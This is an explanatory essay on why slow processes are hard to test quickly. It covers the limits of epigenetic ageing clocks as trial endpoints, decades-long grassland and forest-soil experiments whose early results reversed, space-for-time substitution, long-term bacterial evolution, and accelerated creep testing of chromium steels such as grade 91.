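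Waziry and colleagues calculate from studies of untreated people that a 2% to 3% lower DunedinPACE is associated with a risk of death as much as 10% to 15% lower. But people who differ by that much may have differed for decades. Ageing 2% to 3% more slowly for fifty years would leave a person 1 to 1.5 years younger, which would lower their death rate by 8% to 12%. Doing so for two years would lower it by about half a percent. If the clock is right, the dieters would have to keep dieting for most of their adult lives to get the larger reduction.

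Nobody has checked this, because CALERIE's follow-up ended with the diet. Checking would take a long time, since a group of 220 people aged about 40 has fewer than one death every two years at the usual death rates.

### Testing the clocks on many treatments

Researchers who can choose among a dozen ageing clocks may well find one that falls by chance. If the clocks were independent, a useless treatment would have a 46% chance of showing a statistically significant change in at least one at the usual 5% level. Real clocks overlap, so the true chance is lower, but researchers are just as tempted to report the clock that changed.

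Borrus and colleagues reanalysed data from three studies in which a single ageing clock had fallen after a change of diet, exercise or supplements, and calculated eleven more clocks for each. None of the additional clocks fell significantly. In a study of folic acid and vitamin B12, ten of the eleven rose.

Small trials are especially prone to strange readings. *A Multidomain Lifestyle Intervention*, a trial in frail older adults, had methylation data for only 24 people. Over six months, PhenoAge fell by 0.9 years in the 16 who received the programme of lifestyle changes and rose by 4.1 years in the eight who did not. The difference was statistically significant, but most of it came from the eight untreated people, whose PhenoAge rose about eight times as fast as calendar time.

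*Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* (Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 16 clocks and 51 treatment studies. Clocks fitted to the risk of death or the pace of decline responded more consistently than those fitted to calendar age, particularly in their less noisy versions. DunedinPACE fell significantly in 16 studies and rose in one. In patients with arthritis or bowel disease, drugs that block the inflammatory protein TNF lowered readings on nearly all the newer clocks by similar amounts. Two Mediterranean diets also gave consistent results in healthy people.

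The results still depended on the choice of clock. An updated version of GrimAge fell in eight of 14 drug studies but in only one of 15 lifestyle studies, while DunedinPACE fell in eight of the lifestyle studies. The clocks also responded much more strongly in people who were ill. Across the 41 studies of healthy people, no clock's average fall remained significant after the team corrected for the number of clocks tested. This is a problem for ageing drugs, which are meant mainly for people who are still well. The difference between ill and healthy people also suggests that a fall in a clock may often mean that a disease has improved.

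Clock readings can also rise very quickly. Borrus and colleagues found that PCPhenoAge, PCGrimAge and DunedinPACE all rose after major surgery, cancer treatment and infection with the COVID-19 virus. They treat these events as a check that the clocks work, since each event can raise the risk of death. But the surgery study took its second blood sample a day after the first, and earlier research found that such rises are reversible, so the rise after surgery looks more like a response to injury than like ageing. When the team adjusted for shifts in the mix of white blood cells, the typical rise after surgery shrank by 77%.

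### A clock has to predict what a drug does

These comparisons show which clocks move together and which are mostly noise, but they cannot show that lowering a clock's reading lengthens life. The evidence that clocks predict death comes mostly from people who are not taking the drug being tested. As with premature heartbeats and bone density, that evidence cannot show whether the drug has other effects that do not act through what the clock measures.

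A treatment might therefore lower a clock's estimate of age without prolonging life. *Turning back time*, a review of treatments that have lowered the newer clocks, lists statins, exercise and a plant-rich diet, but also ketamine infusions and umbilical cord plasma, which nobody has shown to prolong life. If all of these lower the clock, a regulator cannot use the clock alone to decide which ones to approve.

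A clock can also miss a real benefit. Rapamycin may lengthen mouse lives partly by delaying cancer, and a clock based on white blood cells might not reflect the absence of a liver tumour. Stopping smoking is among the surest known ways to live longer, yet in the smoking study that Sehgal and colleagues analysed, only one of the less noisy newer clocks fell significantly. The study may have been too small or too short to show a change in the others, but a trial that relied on one of them would still have missed the benefit of stopping.

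To work out how far an ageing clock's reading must fall to predict a benefit, researchers would need a set of randomised trials that measured both the marker and the outcome, like those the SABRE team had for bone density. No drug is known to slow human ageing, so the field lacks the most important of these trials. New ones would take as long as the lifespan trials that clocks are supposed to replace.

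### Old blood from finished trials

Many suitable trials have already happened. Statins, blood-pressure drugs and diabetes drugs were all tested in large trials in which people aged, fell ill and died, and some of those trials kept frozen blood samples. A laboratory can measure an ageing clock in blood drawn 20 years ago, even if the clock was invented later. The years of waiting have therefore already passed, but researchers still have to find the samples, get permission to use them and run the tests.

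The project Finding Aging Biomarkers by Searching Existing Trials (FAST), at Columbia University, is taking this approach. Belsky Lab's *Finding Aging Biomarkers by Searching Existing Trials (FAST)* lists six trials that have joined:

- the Diabetes Prevention Program, which tested metformin and changes in lifestyle
- SELECT, which tested whether semaglutide prevents heart attacks and strokes in overweight people with heart disease
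- DEFINE-HF and PRESERVED-HF, which tested dapagliflozin in people with heart failure
- VIBRANT, which tested whether rapamycin preserves ovarian function in healthy young women
- CALERIE, whose stored samples include muscle and fat as well as blood, according to ISBER, a society for sample collections.

Researchers can use these trials to see which markers change when a drug succeeds, and in SELECT they can compare the change with heart attacks. But the trials are not equivalent to SABRE's, which all recorded fractures. The six in FAST were designed to measure different outcomes, from diabetes to core body temperature, and none was designed to measure lifespan. Independent checks will also matter, because Daniel Belsky, who leads FAST, is an inventor of DunedinPACE.

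FAST is part of PROSPR, a programme that the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) launched to make trials of ageing drugs practical. ARPA-H will spend up to $144 million over five years on seven teams, and wants trials that last one to three years instead of decades. A team led by Stanford University is combining health records and data from wearable devices into a score meant to predict death, disease and hospital stays over the next 20 years. The team will then test whether a one-year lifestyle programme changes the score, but PROSPR will end too soon to show whether people whose scores improve go on to live longer.

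Mice could supply part of the missing evidence. The Interventions Testing Program has tested drugs that extend mouse lifespan and drugs that don't, and its mice die within a few years. Researchers could measure how each drug changes a mouse clock in middle age and compare those changes with the lifespans that follow. If the changes didn't predict lifespan, there would be little reason to trust human clocks. A match would support the idea behind the clocks, but human clocks would still need their own validation because they use different sites and people die of different diseases.

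Some PROSPR teams may be able to avoid the problem by measuring something that matters directly to people. Researchers in San Antonio plan a phase 3 trial of rapamycin, semaglutide and a third approved drug in healthy people in their sixties, to see whether the drugs slow the decline in physical and mental function. Walking and thinking get measurably worse within a few years at that age, and people who keep those abilities have benefited whether or not their ageing-clock readings change. The trial could give a useful answer in three years, but it would not show how long the participants live.

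## Grassland and soil experiments that run for decades

Grasslands and forests can take decades to respond fully to a change in the air or soil, but few experiments on them last that long. *Unexpected reversal of C3 versus C4 grass response to elevated CO2* (Reich, Hobbie and colleagues, 2018) notes that an influential review of open-air experiments with extra carbon dioxide drew mostly on studies of three years or less. A few field experiments have now run for more than twenty or thirty years, and in several of them the later results contradicted the early ones.

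### A reversal after twelve years

One of the longest is BioCON (Biodiversity, CO2 and Nitrogen), which ecologists set up in 1997 at Cedar Creek in Minnesota. *Nitrogen and CO2 enrichment interact to decrease biodiversity impact* (2025) describes its main part as 296 plots, each two metres square, in six open-air rings. Three rings receive an extra 180 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and half the plots in every ring receive nitrogen fertiliser. Atmospheric carbon dioxide rose by about 65 parts per million between 1989 and 2021, and at that rate a rise of 180 would take nearly 90 years. Adding the gas directly spares researchers most of that time, but they must still wait for the plants and soil to respond.

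Reich and colleagues used 88 plots to compare C3 and C4 grasses. In C3 plants, which include most plant species, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide sometimes reacts with oxygen instead, which wastes carbon. Extra carbon dioxide reduces this waste. C4 plants concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves before the enzyme acts, so they should gain little from more of it in the air. Short experiments had supported this prediction so well that many climate models include it.

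For the first 12 years, BioCON supported it too. Extra carbon dioxide increased the total mass of plants, above and below ground, by an average of 20% in the C3 plots and 1% in the C4 plots. Over the next eight years, the C3 plots had 2% less plant mass than plots in ordinary air, and the C4 plots had 24% more. Averages over five-year periods show a gradual change:

| Years of treatment | Effect of extra carbon dioxide on C3 grasses | Effect on C4 grasses |
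|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | about +20% | −2% |
| 6 to 10 | about +20% | about +7% |
| 11 to 15 | +10% | about +7% |
| 16 to 20 | −2% | +31% |

More plots would have let the team measure the early difference more precisely, but the team would still have been wrong about the later years.

The best candidate for the cause of the reversal is soil nitrogen, which plants can use only after microbes release it from dead plant matter. In C3 plots, extra carbon dioxide at first sped up this release and later slowed it, while in C4 plots the opposite happened. Differences in nitrogen release accounted for 82% of the variation in the growth response across the two groups and four periods. However, that figure is based on only eight points, and plants also affect nitrogen release through the dead matter they supply. Reich and colleagues call nitrogen a partial explanation and do not know why its release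 changed as it did. The cause doesn't seem to lie in the leaves, because the effect of carbon dioxide on photosynthesis showed no matching reversal. Changes in temperature and rainfall did not explain the reversal either.

Other BioCON results have reversed. In *High CO2 dampens then amplifies N-induced diversity loss over 24 years*, Reich, Mohanbabu and colleagues (2024) followed 108 plots that began with 9 or 16 species. Nitrogen fertiliser usually reduces the number of species, because a few fast growers shade out the rest. In the first eight years, it cut the number by 13% in ordinary air and 5% in air with extra carbon dioxide. In the last eight years, the losses were 7% and 19% respectively. By then the two treatments together were producing more plant mass and deeper shade, and a tall C4 grass, big bluestem, had become dominant. *The effect of diversity on disease reverses from dilution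 to amplification* describes another reversal, over 22 years, in how plant diversity affects a rust fungus that infects big bluestem.

C4 grasses may not always gain in the end. Reich and colleagues cite an experiment combining extra carbon dioxide with warming in which C4 grasses were ahead after three years and C3 grasses after six. But evidence from outside BioCON now shows that wild C4 grasses can benefit. In *Increasing CO2 levels fertilize C4 grass production*, Simpson, Staver and colleagues (2026) analysed 32 years of records from 533 plots in South Africa's Kruger National Park and estimated that annual grass production had risen by 28%. The park has no comparison plots kept at the earlier carbon dioxide level, so the team attributed the rise to carbon dioxide by ruling out rainfall, grazing and nitrogen pollution.

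Simpson and colleagues also pooled 70 experiments and found that extra carbon dioxide increased the aboveground growth of C4 grasses by about 40% when water was short, but had no clear effect when water was plentiful. With more carbon dioxide, the grasses can narrow their leaf pores and so lose less water. The length of the experiment made little difference to the results. A short test in dry soil could therefore have revealed this benefit, whereas the change in nitrogen supply at BioCON took more than a decade to appear.

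### Carbon loss from heated soil

In 1991, researchers began heating soil in the Harvard Forest, in Massachusetts, to find out how much carbon it would release as the climate warms. The experiment has 18 plots, each six metres square, in six groups of three. One plot in each group has buried electric cables that keep the soil 5 °C warmer than its surroundings. Another has unpowered cables, to separate the effect of heating from that of digging, and the third has no cables. Five degrees was near the top of the range that climate scientists were projecting when the study began, according to the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Decades-Long Study Finds 'Stable' Soil Carbon Degrades* (2026).

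After ten years, the carbon loss seemed to have ended. In *Soil Warming and Carbon-Cycle Feedbacks to the Climate System* (2002), Melillo, Steudler and colleagues called the response "small and short-lived" and concluded that the soil held only a limited amount of easily decomposed carbon. They also found that warming released nitrogen, which could help trees grow and store at least as much carbon as the soil had lost. They therefore questioned climate models that predicted large, long-lasting releases from forest soils.

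Soil carbon loss then resumed. In *Long-term pattern and magnitude of soil carbon feedback to the climate system* (2017), Melillo, Frey and colleagues divided 26 years of measurements into four phases.

| Phase | Years | Carbon loss caused by heating |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1991 to 2000 | about three-quarters of the total |
| II | 2001 to 2007 | none measurable |
| III | 2008 to 2013 | about a quarter of the total |
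| IV | 2014 to 2016 | none measurable |

The total loss was an estimated 1,510 grams of carbon per square metre, or 17% of the carbon originally in the top 60 centimetres. This was a third higher than the ten-year loss of about 1,130 grams. The early report had captured most of the loss up to 2016 but was wrong that the loss had ended.

Melillo and colleagues think the microbes changed once they had used up the easily decomposed carbon. During phase II, the mass of microbes in the heated plots fell, and the mix of species shifted. In phase III, the potential activity of enzymes that break down lignin, the tough material in wood, was about four times as high in the heated surface soil. The microbes had apparently begun to use carbon that they had not used before.

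The team estimated the 17% figure indirectly, by measuring all the carbon dioxide leaving the soil, including what roots release, and subtracting the roots' share using a model based on a single year of measurements. When it measured soil carbon directly, it found a 31% loss from the surface layer of leaf litter and humus but no significant change in the top 30 centimetres of mineral soil below.

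The newest results, from soil collected in 2023, fit the idea that microbes are reaching more resistant material. *Three decades of continuous warming in temperate forests destabilizes persistent forms of soil organic matter* (San Román, Frey and colleagues, 2026) reports that heating more than halved the surface layer's concentration of certain plant waxes that soil scientists had expected to resist decay. Total carbon was also lower in the heated plots, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the waxes make up only a small part of that carbon. The finding shows that supposedly stable compounds can break down, but not how much carbon the soil will lose as a result.

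### The slow stores behind the wait

Ecosystems respond slowly partly because they contain large stocks, such as soil nitrogen, that grow or shrink a little each year. *Elevated CO2 and warming intensify plant reliance on soil nitrogen reserves* (2026) reports a two-year experiment in a mountain grassland where plants took 82% to 88% of their nitrogen from the soil's own stock, despite heavy fertilising. Extra carbon dioxide and warming made them take more. A short experiment can therefore record good growth while the stock that supports it is shrinking.

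The same uncertainty applies to a mature oak forest given extra carbon dioxide. *Faster-and-tighter nitrogen cycle supports mature forest productivity under elevated CO2* (2026) found that after six years the trees had grown more and microbes were releasing nitrogen about 30% faster. The supply of accessible nitrogen may eventually limit this growth, as it may have in BioCON's C3 plots. Because six years is a small part of an oak's life, the experiment mostly measures how existing trees grow and provides little evidence about which seedlings will replace them.

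Soil carbon changes slowly, and measurement uncertainty further delays detection of the change. At Harvard Forest, the directly measured loss from the surface layer had an uncertainty of 300 grams per square metre. Even in the fastest decade, heating removed only about 113 grams per square metre a year from the whole soil. More plots would reduce the uncertainty and reveal a steady loss sooner, but they would not make the microbes change sooner. *Increased Belowground Carbon Allocation Reduces Soil Carbon Losses Under Long-Term Warming* (2025) cites a review of 47 forest-warming experiments that found no clear overall change in soil carbon, though losses tended to be larger in longer experiments.

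Results also depend on sampling depth. In *Substantial Deep-Soil Carbon Losses Outweigh Topsoil Gains in European Beech Forests* (2025), Mayer, Dolschak and colleagues compared soils with their state in the 1980s and found large carbon losses below 20 centimetres. Sampling only the topsoil would have shown a gain.

Finally, species take time to replace one another. Big bluestem took years to dominate the mixed plots at BioCON, and its shade had its full effect on other plants only after that. In a forest, replacement can take longer than a researcher's career, because a tree badly suited to a new climate may stand for decades before it dies and makes room for another.

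### Comparing places in place of waiting

Ecologists often try to avoid the wait by comparing sites. To learn what a field will look like 50 years after farming stops, they can visit one abandoned 50 years ago. To predict the effect of two degrees of warming, they can study a place that is already two degrees warmer. This method, called space-for-time substitution, can replace decades of observation with a season or two of fieldwork. But it assumes that the sites differ only in age or climate, and that the older or warmer site shows what the other will become.

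Ponderosa pine is a clear case where the assumption fails. Trees at warmer sites grow faster, which suggests that warming should help the species. But according to the University of Arizona's *Scientists might be using a flawed strategy*, the trees grew smaller rings in warmer years everywhere the team looked. *A species' response to spatial climatic variation does not predict its response to climate change* (Perret, Evans and Sax, 2024) compared predictions from both patterns with growth since 1980. Predictions based on differences between years matched well, but those based on differences between sites were wrong in both size and direction. Populations at warm sites may have adapted to heat over many generations, which a tree already growing at a cool site cannot do.

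Yang and Anderegg (2026), in *Divergent Spatial and Temporal Sensitivities of Forest Biomass to Climate*, made the comparison for forests worldwide, using satellite estimates from 2000 to 2019. They measured how the carbon in trees differed between warmer and cooler places nearby, and between warmer and cooler years at each place. For most forests, a place one degree warmer held anywhere from 7.8 tonnes less carbon per hectare to 5.0 tonnes more. For a year one degree warmer, the range was only from 0.8 tonnes less to 1.0 tonne more. The two measures barely correlated. Projections to 2100 based on differences between places often showed a loss of carbon, while those based on differences between years generally showed a gain.

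This disagreement does not show that the comparison between years is right. Twenty years of data mostly show how an existing forest responds to an unusually warm year, while differences between places also reflect which trees have grown there over centuries. Either comparison could fail to predict how forests respond to a century of steady warming, and satellite records are too short to check.

Space-for-time substitution works better when organisms respond quickly. In *Space-for-Time Substitution Works in Everglades Ecological Forecasting Models*, Banet and Trexler (2013) used it to predict how the bluefin killifish, a small fish, would respond when parts of the Florida wetland dried out. Predictions from comparing sites were about as good as those from long records, and sometimes better, as long as conditions stayed within the range already observed. They suggest that the method suits ecosystems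 whose sites are similar and well connected. *Phenological responses to temperature are similar across spatial and temporal gradients* (2026) reports that the seasonal timing of plants in Europe responds to temperature similarly across sites and over time, which makes sense because leafing and flowering can respond to temperature within a single year.

Even fast-moving animals can break the rule. *Decomposing the spatial and temporal effects of climate on bird populations* used 23 years of counts of 39 bird species in the mountains of northern Europe. The effects of climate across places often differed in direction from its effects over time, sometimes within the same species. A bird can fly to a better site in one season, but the plants and insects it depends on may take much longer to move.

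Comparing sites can also complement an experiment. In *Plant community composition mediates both large transient decline and predicted long-term recovery*, Saleska, Shaw and colleagues heated mountain meadows for ten years, and the soil lost about 200 grams of carbon per square metre, give or take 150. They then used meadows in different natural climates to estimate what would happen after the plant species had changed, and predicted that the carbon would recover. This prediction depends on the meadows being comparable.

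### Evolution in a flask

Another way to save time is to study organisms that reproduce quickly. Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment began in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli*. Lenski's *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes how researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask every day. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.7 generations, until they run out of glucose. At their fastest rate, they could go through more than ten times as many generations in a day. Even so, 10,000 generations take only about four years, whereas a plant that reproduced once a year would need 10,000 years.

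Even at this speed, important results took decades. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* notes that a biologist might once have expected the bacteria to stop improving after a few thousand generations. The experiment reached that point within its first few years, but the bacteria were still adapting after 61,500 generations. Fitness, the measure of improvement, is how well the evolved bacteria compete against their ancestor in the same flask, so a fitter population does not necessarily grow faster on its own.

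The rarest change took even longer. The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. Leiby, Harcombe and Marx (2012), in *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate*, report that one population gained this ability after 31,000 generations, or almost 13 years of daily transfers. None of the other 11 had done so by 50,000 generations. According to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, a first mutation allows weak use of citrate, but bacteria with it must survive competition long enough to acquire a second mutation that allows full use. Early in the experiment, bacteria with more helpful mutations could outcompete them, and that competition took many generations to subside.

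Researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later, so they can rerun a period of evolution without starting again from 1988, which no one can do with a forest. The flasks are a good stand-in for questions about mutation and natural selection, but they hold one asexual species in a simple sugar solution, without soil, viruses or changing seasons, so they cannot show when a grassland will run short of nitrogen.

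### Why models need the long records

A computer can simulate a century of soil in minutes, but the simulation depends on rates that someone has to measure. A simple model divides soil carbon into pools that decay at different speeds. If plants add carbon at a constant rate and warming multiplies every decay rate by q, the carbon lost after t years is

loss = Σ Cᵢ(1 − 1/q)(1 − e^(−qkᵢt))

Here Cᵢ is the carbon in pool i before warming, and kᵢ is the fraction of it that decays each year. The sum adds up the losses from all the pools.

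Suppose a square metre of soil has 1,000 grams in a fast pool that turns over in five years and 8,000 grams in a slow pool, and warming speeds up decay by 40%. If the slow pool turns over in 100 years, the soil loses about 570 grams in the first decade and 2,000 in a century. If it turns over in 1,000 years, the soil loses about 300 grams in the first decade and 580 in a century. The two forecasts differ by only 270 grams after ten years, which is less than the uncertainty in the measured loss from Harvard Forest's surface layer. Ten years of data may therefore fit both models, even though one predicts more than three times as much loss after a century.

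A model of this kind also cannot reproduce the four phases observed at Harvard Forest. Each pool loses carbon fastest at the start and then more slowly, so however many pools the model has, the total loss can slow down but cannot stop for seven years and then resume. The model would need another mechanism, such as microbes that change which carbon they use. Researchers had little reason to include such a change, and no data to fit it to, until the loss resumed in the experiment's eighteenth year.

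Models that simulate the whole planet have related problems. Yang and Anderegg found that these models reproduced differences in forest carbon between places better than changes over time. A model can therefore map today's forests well and still be wrong about how they will respond to warming. As with the concrete model, later researchers are the ones who save time, because they can use a model that has passed a test against long records to explore climates that nobody has tried on a plot.

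### What a ten-year result can support

Ten years is enough to measure a process that settles quickly. *Strong photosynthetic acclimation and enhanced water use efficiency* reports 21 years of leaf measurements at BioCON, in which extra carbon dioxide raised photosynthesis in C3 plants by an average of 12.9%, well below what theory predicted. The plants had begun to adjust in the first year, and the adjustment did not strengthen with time, so a short study of photosynthesis would have given nearly the right answer. The leaf result would still have been a poor basis for predicting grass growth in year 20, because growth also depends on soil nitrogen.

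A ten-year result can also show that an effect is possible and how large it has been so far, but it cannot establish that the effect has ended or will continue unless the soil stores that drive it have had time to adjust. A levelling-off is particularly hard to interpret. At Harvard Forest, it could have meant either that the soil had run out of easily decomposed carbon or that microbes had not yet begun to decompose the rest.

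The length of a treatment can also affect whether its damage is reversible. In 1982, ecologists at Cedar Creek began another experiment, in which they fertilised grassland at different rates. *Prolonged Nutrient Enrichment Slows the Recovery of Biodiversity and Productivity* (2026) reports that in plots fertilised for ten years, plant diversity recovered within a decade of stopping if the rates had been light to moderate, but was still low after two decades if they had been high. The team also stopped fertilising some plots after 32 years, and found that the longer treatment made recovery slower. That comparison took 32 years of fertilising and another decade of observing the regrowth.

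## Heating steel to predict creep over decades

Engineers can heat steel until it deteriorates hundreds of times faster than it would in use, whereas ecologists cannot fit thirty years of change in a grassland into one year. Engineers use this method to study creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under a steady load. (Loads that rise and fall cause a different kind of damage, fatigue.) A steam pipe in a power station can carry its load for years, stretching a little all the time, and then split.

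Engineers express the load as stress, the force per unit area, in megapascals (MPa). To set the highest stress a pipe may carry, they normally need to know what stress would break the steel in 100,000 hours, or 11.4 years, according to *Catalog of NIMS creep data sheets* (2020). That limit determines how thick the pipe's walls must be, according to Sawada's *Material Degradation of Heat-Resistant Steels during Long-Term Creep Exposure* (2026). Designers of some new nuclear reactors need a figure for 60 years, which is more than 500,000 hours. A metallurgist who tested new alloys one after another, waiting 11.4 years for each result, could test about three in a career.

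### How heat shortens the test

Most of the changes that weaken hot metal require atoms to move, and an atom can move only when it has enough energy to get past its neighbours. The share of atoms with that much energy rises steeply with temperature. The Arrhenius law gives the resulting rate:

rate = A e^(−E/kT)

Here T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273), k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin) and A is a constant for the process. E is the activation energy, the barrier that the atoms have to cross, in electronvolts (eV). Dividing the rate at the test temperature, T₂, by the rate at the temperature of use, T₁, gives the acceleration factor:

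acceleration factor = e^((E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

Raising the temperature from 25 °C to 85 °C speeds up a process about 96-fold if its activation energy is 0.7 eV, but only about 26-fold if it is 0.5 eV. A thousand hours in the oven would then represent about eleven years of use in the first case and three years in the second. Engineers apply the same law to many products, including batteries in storage, and estimate the activation energy by testing at several temperatures.

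Even with an accurate activation energy, a heated test predicts a part's life only if the same mechanism causes failure in the test and in use. Suppose a part fails after 1,000 hours at 85 °C through a process with an activation energy of 0.7 eV. Its predicted life at 25 °C is 96,000 hours. A second process, with an activation energy of 0.5 eV, would take 2,000 hours to break the part at 85 °C, so the part fails in the test before this process can break it. At 25 °C, the second process breaks the part first, after 52,000 hours.

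Creep adds a complication, because its activation energy can vary with stress. The usual way to handle this is the Larson-Miller parameter, which dates from 1952. If the time to rupture, t, is inversely proportional to the Arrhenius rate, then

log t = E/(2.3kT) − C

where t is in hours, the logarithm is to base 10, and C is a constant. The method assumes that stress changes E but not C. Rearranging the equation gives

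T(C + log t) = E/(2.3k)

The left-hand side is the Larson-Miller parameter. Since the right-hand side depends only on stress, tests at one stress and several temperatures should all give the same value. Engineers often take C to be 20. With C at 20, a stress that breaks a part in 100,000 hours at 600 °C gives a parameter of about 21,830. The same stress should break the part in about 4,400 hours (six months) at 650 °C and 270 hours (eleven days) at 700 °C.

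These predictions depend heavily on C. *Temperature dependence of creep rupture life of long-term serviced Grade 91 steel* (Yaguchi, Kanai and Tamura, 2025) gives the example of a specimen that breaks after 10,000 hours at 650 °C. Its predicted life at 600 °C is about 60,000 hours if C is 10, 240,000 hours if C is 20 and 890,000 hours if C is 30.

### Chromium steels that weakened late

Grade 91 steel contains about 9% chromium and 1% molybdenum, with a little vanadium and niobium. Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed it in the 1970s, and power companies adopted it because it tolerates hotter steam, which makes a plant more efficient. In 1995 the European Creep Collaborative Committee, which pools creep tests from many laboratories, estimated the steel's 100,000-hour strength at 600 °C to be 94 MPa. Of the roughly 1,500 specimens that had broken by then, 84% had lasted less than 10,000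 hours and only 11 had lasted more than 50,000.

In *New Creep Rupture Assessment of Grade 91*, Cipolla and Gabrel repeated the analysis for the committee with data collected up to 2005, which included 32 specimens that broke after more than 50,000 hours. Two equations that could follow a late bend in the data gave lower strengths. The Larson-Miller method still gave 94 MPa, which they call a dangerous overestimate. It was fitted to data that included the same long tests, but specimens that broke within 10,000 hours made up four-fifths of the data and probably had the most influence on the fit.

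Kimura, Taniuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Creep data sheet for 9Cr-1Mo-V-Nb steel tubes, plates and pipe*, report tests on 11 batches of grade 91 steel at Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS). Their preferred analysis, which treats low-stress tests separately, gave the lowest figure.

| Data | Method of analysis | Strength for 100,000 hours at 600 °C |
|---|---|---|
| European committee, 1995 | Official assessment | 94 MPa |
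| European committee, 2005 | Larson-Miller | 94 MPa |
| European committee, 2005 | Two more flexible equations | 86 and 84 MPa |
| NIMS, 2025 | All tests together, four versions | 83 to 87 MPa |
| NIMS, 2025 | Low-stress tests separately | 78 MPa |

The last figure is 17% below the first. Some of the gap may be because the groups tested different batches, and batches that meet the specification can differ tenfold in how long they last at the same stress. But a 17% loss of strength has a large effect on how long the steel lasts. According to the equation that Kimura and colleagues fitted to their low-stress tests, a stress of 94 MPa at 600 °C would break a typical specimen in about 41,000 hours, or less than five years.

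At 600 °C, grade 91 steel tubes weaken more sharply after 10,000 hours than shorter tests suggest. The stress they can bear falls from 189 MPa for 100 hours to 155 MPa for 1,000 hours and 124 MPa for 10,000 hours, a drop of about a fifth each time. Another drop of a fifth would leave 99 MPa at 100,000 hours, but according to the tests the figure is 77 MPa.

Power companies had already met the problem in service. In June 2004 a steam pipe failed at a Japanese power station. Sawada and Kimura (2022) report in *JIS/ASME activities (related to structural materials)* that the investigation found the welded material was weaker than the designers had assumed, and that the unwelded steel had also lost strength. Yaguchi and colleagues cite leaks at welds after about 33,000 hours (less than four years) in grade 122, a steel with about 11% chromium, and after about 65,000 hours (less than seven and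 a half years) in grade 91.

Japan lowered the permitted stress for grade 122 in December 2005. It revised the values for grade 91 and the similar grade 92 in August 2007 (Kimura, Tabuchi and colleagues, 2011, *Long-term creep strength and strength reduction factor for welded joints*), and lowered those for grade 91 again in 2019. In Europe, the 100,000-hour strength of grade 92 at 600 °C fell from 123 to 113 MPa between 1999 and 2005, while the hours of testing it was based on roughly doubled.

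### What changes inside the steel

Grade 91 gets much of its strength from martensite, a fine crystal structure that forms as the hot steel cools, and from tiny particles of carbides and nitrides that hinder deformation. Both deteriorate over the years at 600 °C. Large particles grow as small ones dissolve, and a nitride called Z phase forms and uses up some of the finest particles. Sawada shows a specimen that broke after 80,737 hours at 600 °C, by which time its martensite had disappeared.

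At high stress, the martensite breaks down evenly throughout the steel, but at low stress it breaks down first near the boundaries of the large grains that existed before the steel cooled. The stretching then concentrates in these weakened zones. A short test at service temperature needs a high stress to break the specimen in time, so it gives little information about these weak zones.

Kimura and colleagues found that at high temperatures, specimens that broke within 10,000 hours had often lost more than 80% of their cross-section at the break, but in longer tests at 650 °C the loss could be less than 20%. A component that narrows so little gives much less visible warning before it breaks.

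Short tests can make one steel look much stronger than another even when the advantage will not last. Sawada compares two versions of a 2.25% chromium steel at 550 °C. The martensitic version was far stronger in short tests, but the two were equally strong in the longest tests because both had lost their original structure. Some other steels show no late drop in strength. For one with 5% chromium, *Catalog of NIMS creep data sheets* reports nearly the same trend in short and long tests, so extrapolating from the short ones would have worked.

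### Japan's tests in real time

Japan built many power stations and petrochemical plants in the 1960s using foreign technology and strength figures. To find out whether Japanese steels were as strong, the institute that became NIMS began its own creep tests in 1966, with a target of 100,000 hours. It installed 1,068 testing machines in Tokyo. An emergency generator kept them running through four power failures. Staff kept the temperature within 1.5 °C of its target, and had to repair the temperature sensors after long tests because years of heat had altered their readings. By the Larson-Miller formula, a test at 600 °C that ran 1.5 °C too hot would end about 9% early.

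By August 2019 the project had tested 63 materials, and some specimens had lasted more than 300,000 hours, or 34 years. The laboratory moved to Tsukuba in 2011 and now has 500 machines. Its records include the longest creep tests in the world, according to the National Museum of Nature and Science's *Long-term creep test data and test records ensuring test quality*.

Sawada reports that graphite formed in a carbon steel that broke after 232,983.5 hours, or almost 27 years, at 400 °C. Graphite can start a fracture, and Japanese standards warn of it only above 425 °C. Hotter tests could show that the steel forms graphite, but not whether graphite would form at 400 °C within a plant's lifetime.

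As with other kinds of wear-out, testing more specimens could not replace testing them for longer. The 2005 European database for grade 91 contained 17.9 million hours of testing, or about 2,000 years, but nearly every specimen had broken or had its test stopped before 50,000 hours. The committee could correct its estimate only after more specimens had been tested past 50,000 hours.

### Ways to correct the forecast

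Japan's main remedy is region-splitting analysis, which fits the high-stress and low-stress tests separately. The boundary is half the 0.2% proof stress, which is the stress that leaves a metal permanently 0.2% longer. Below roughly this boundary, the steel as a whole stretches elastically, and creep can concentrate in its weak areas. For grade 91 tubes, the boundary is about 130 MPa at 600 °C and about 95 MPa at 650 °C. Specimens tested at these stresses break in less than a year at 600 °C and in roughly 1,000 hours at 650 °C. Testers can therefore still save time by heating the steel, provided they keep the stress low.

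Splitting the data also changes the conversion to service temperature. Kimura and colleagues found that the best value of C was about 31 for high-stress tests and 20.5 for low-stress ones. Their low-stress equation predicts that a specimen at 78 MPa will break in about 4,200 hours at 650 °C. Converting that result to 600 °C gives about 100,000 hours with the low-stress value of C, but more than 400,000 with the high-stress value.

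Kimura and colleagues conclude that region splitting is the most accurate of the methods they compared. Their comparison is a weak test because they checked each method against the data they had used to fit it. Later tests, which are a better check, gave mixed results. *Re-Evaluation of Long-Term Creep Strength of Base Metal of ASME Grade 91* describes a Japanese review of new data that found no need to change the strength estimates for grades 92 and 122, but found grade 91 weaker than previously estimated. An abstract in the conference session *MF-16-01 Creep and Creep-Fatigue Interaction-1* reports that Japan's 2015 formula for welds in grade 91 agreed well with new tests of up to about 100,000 hours.

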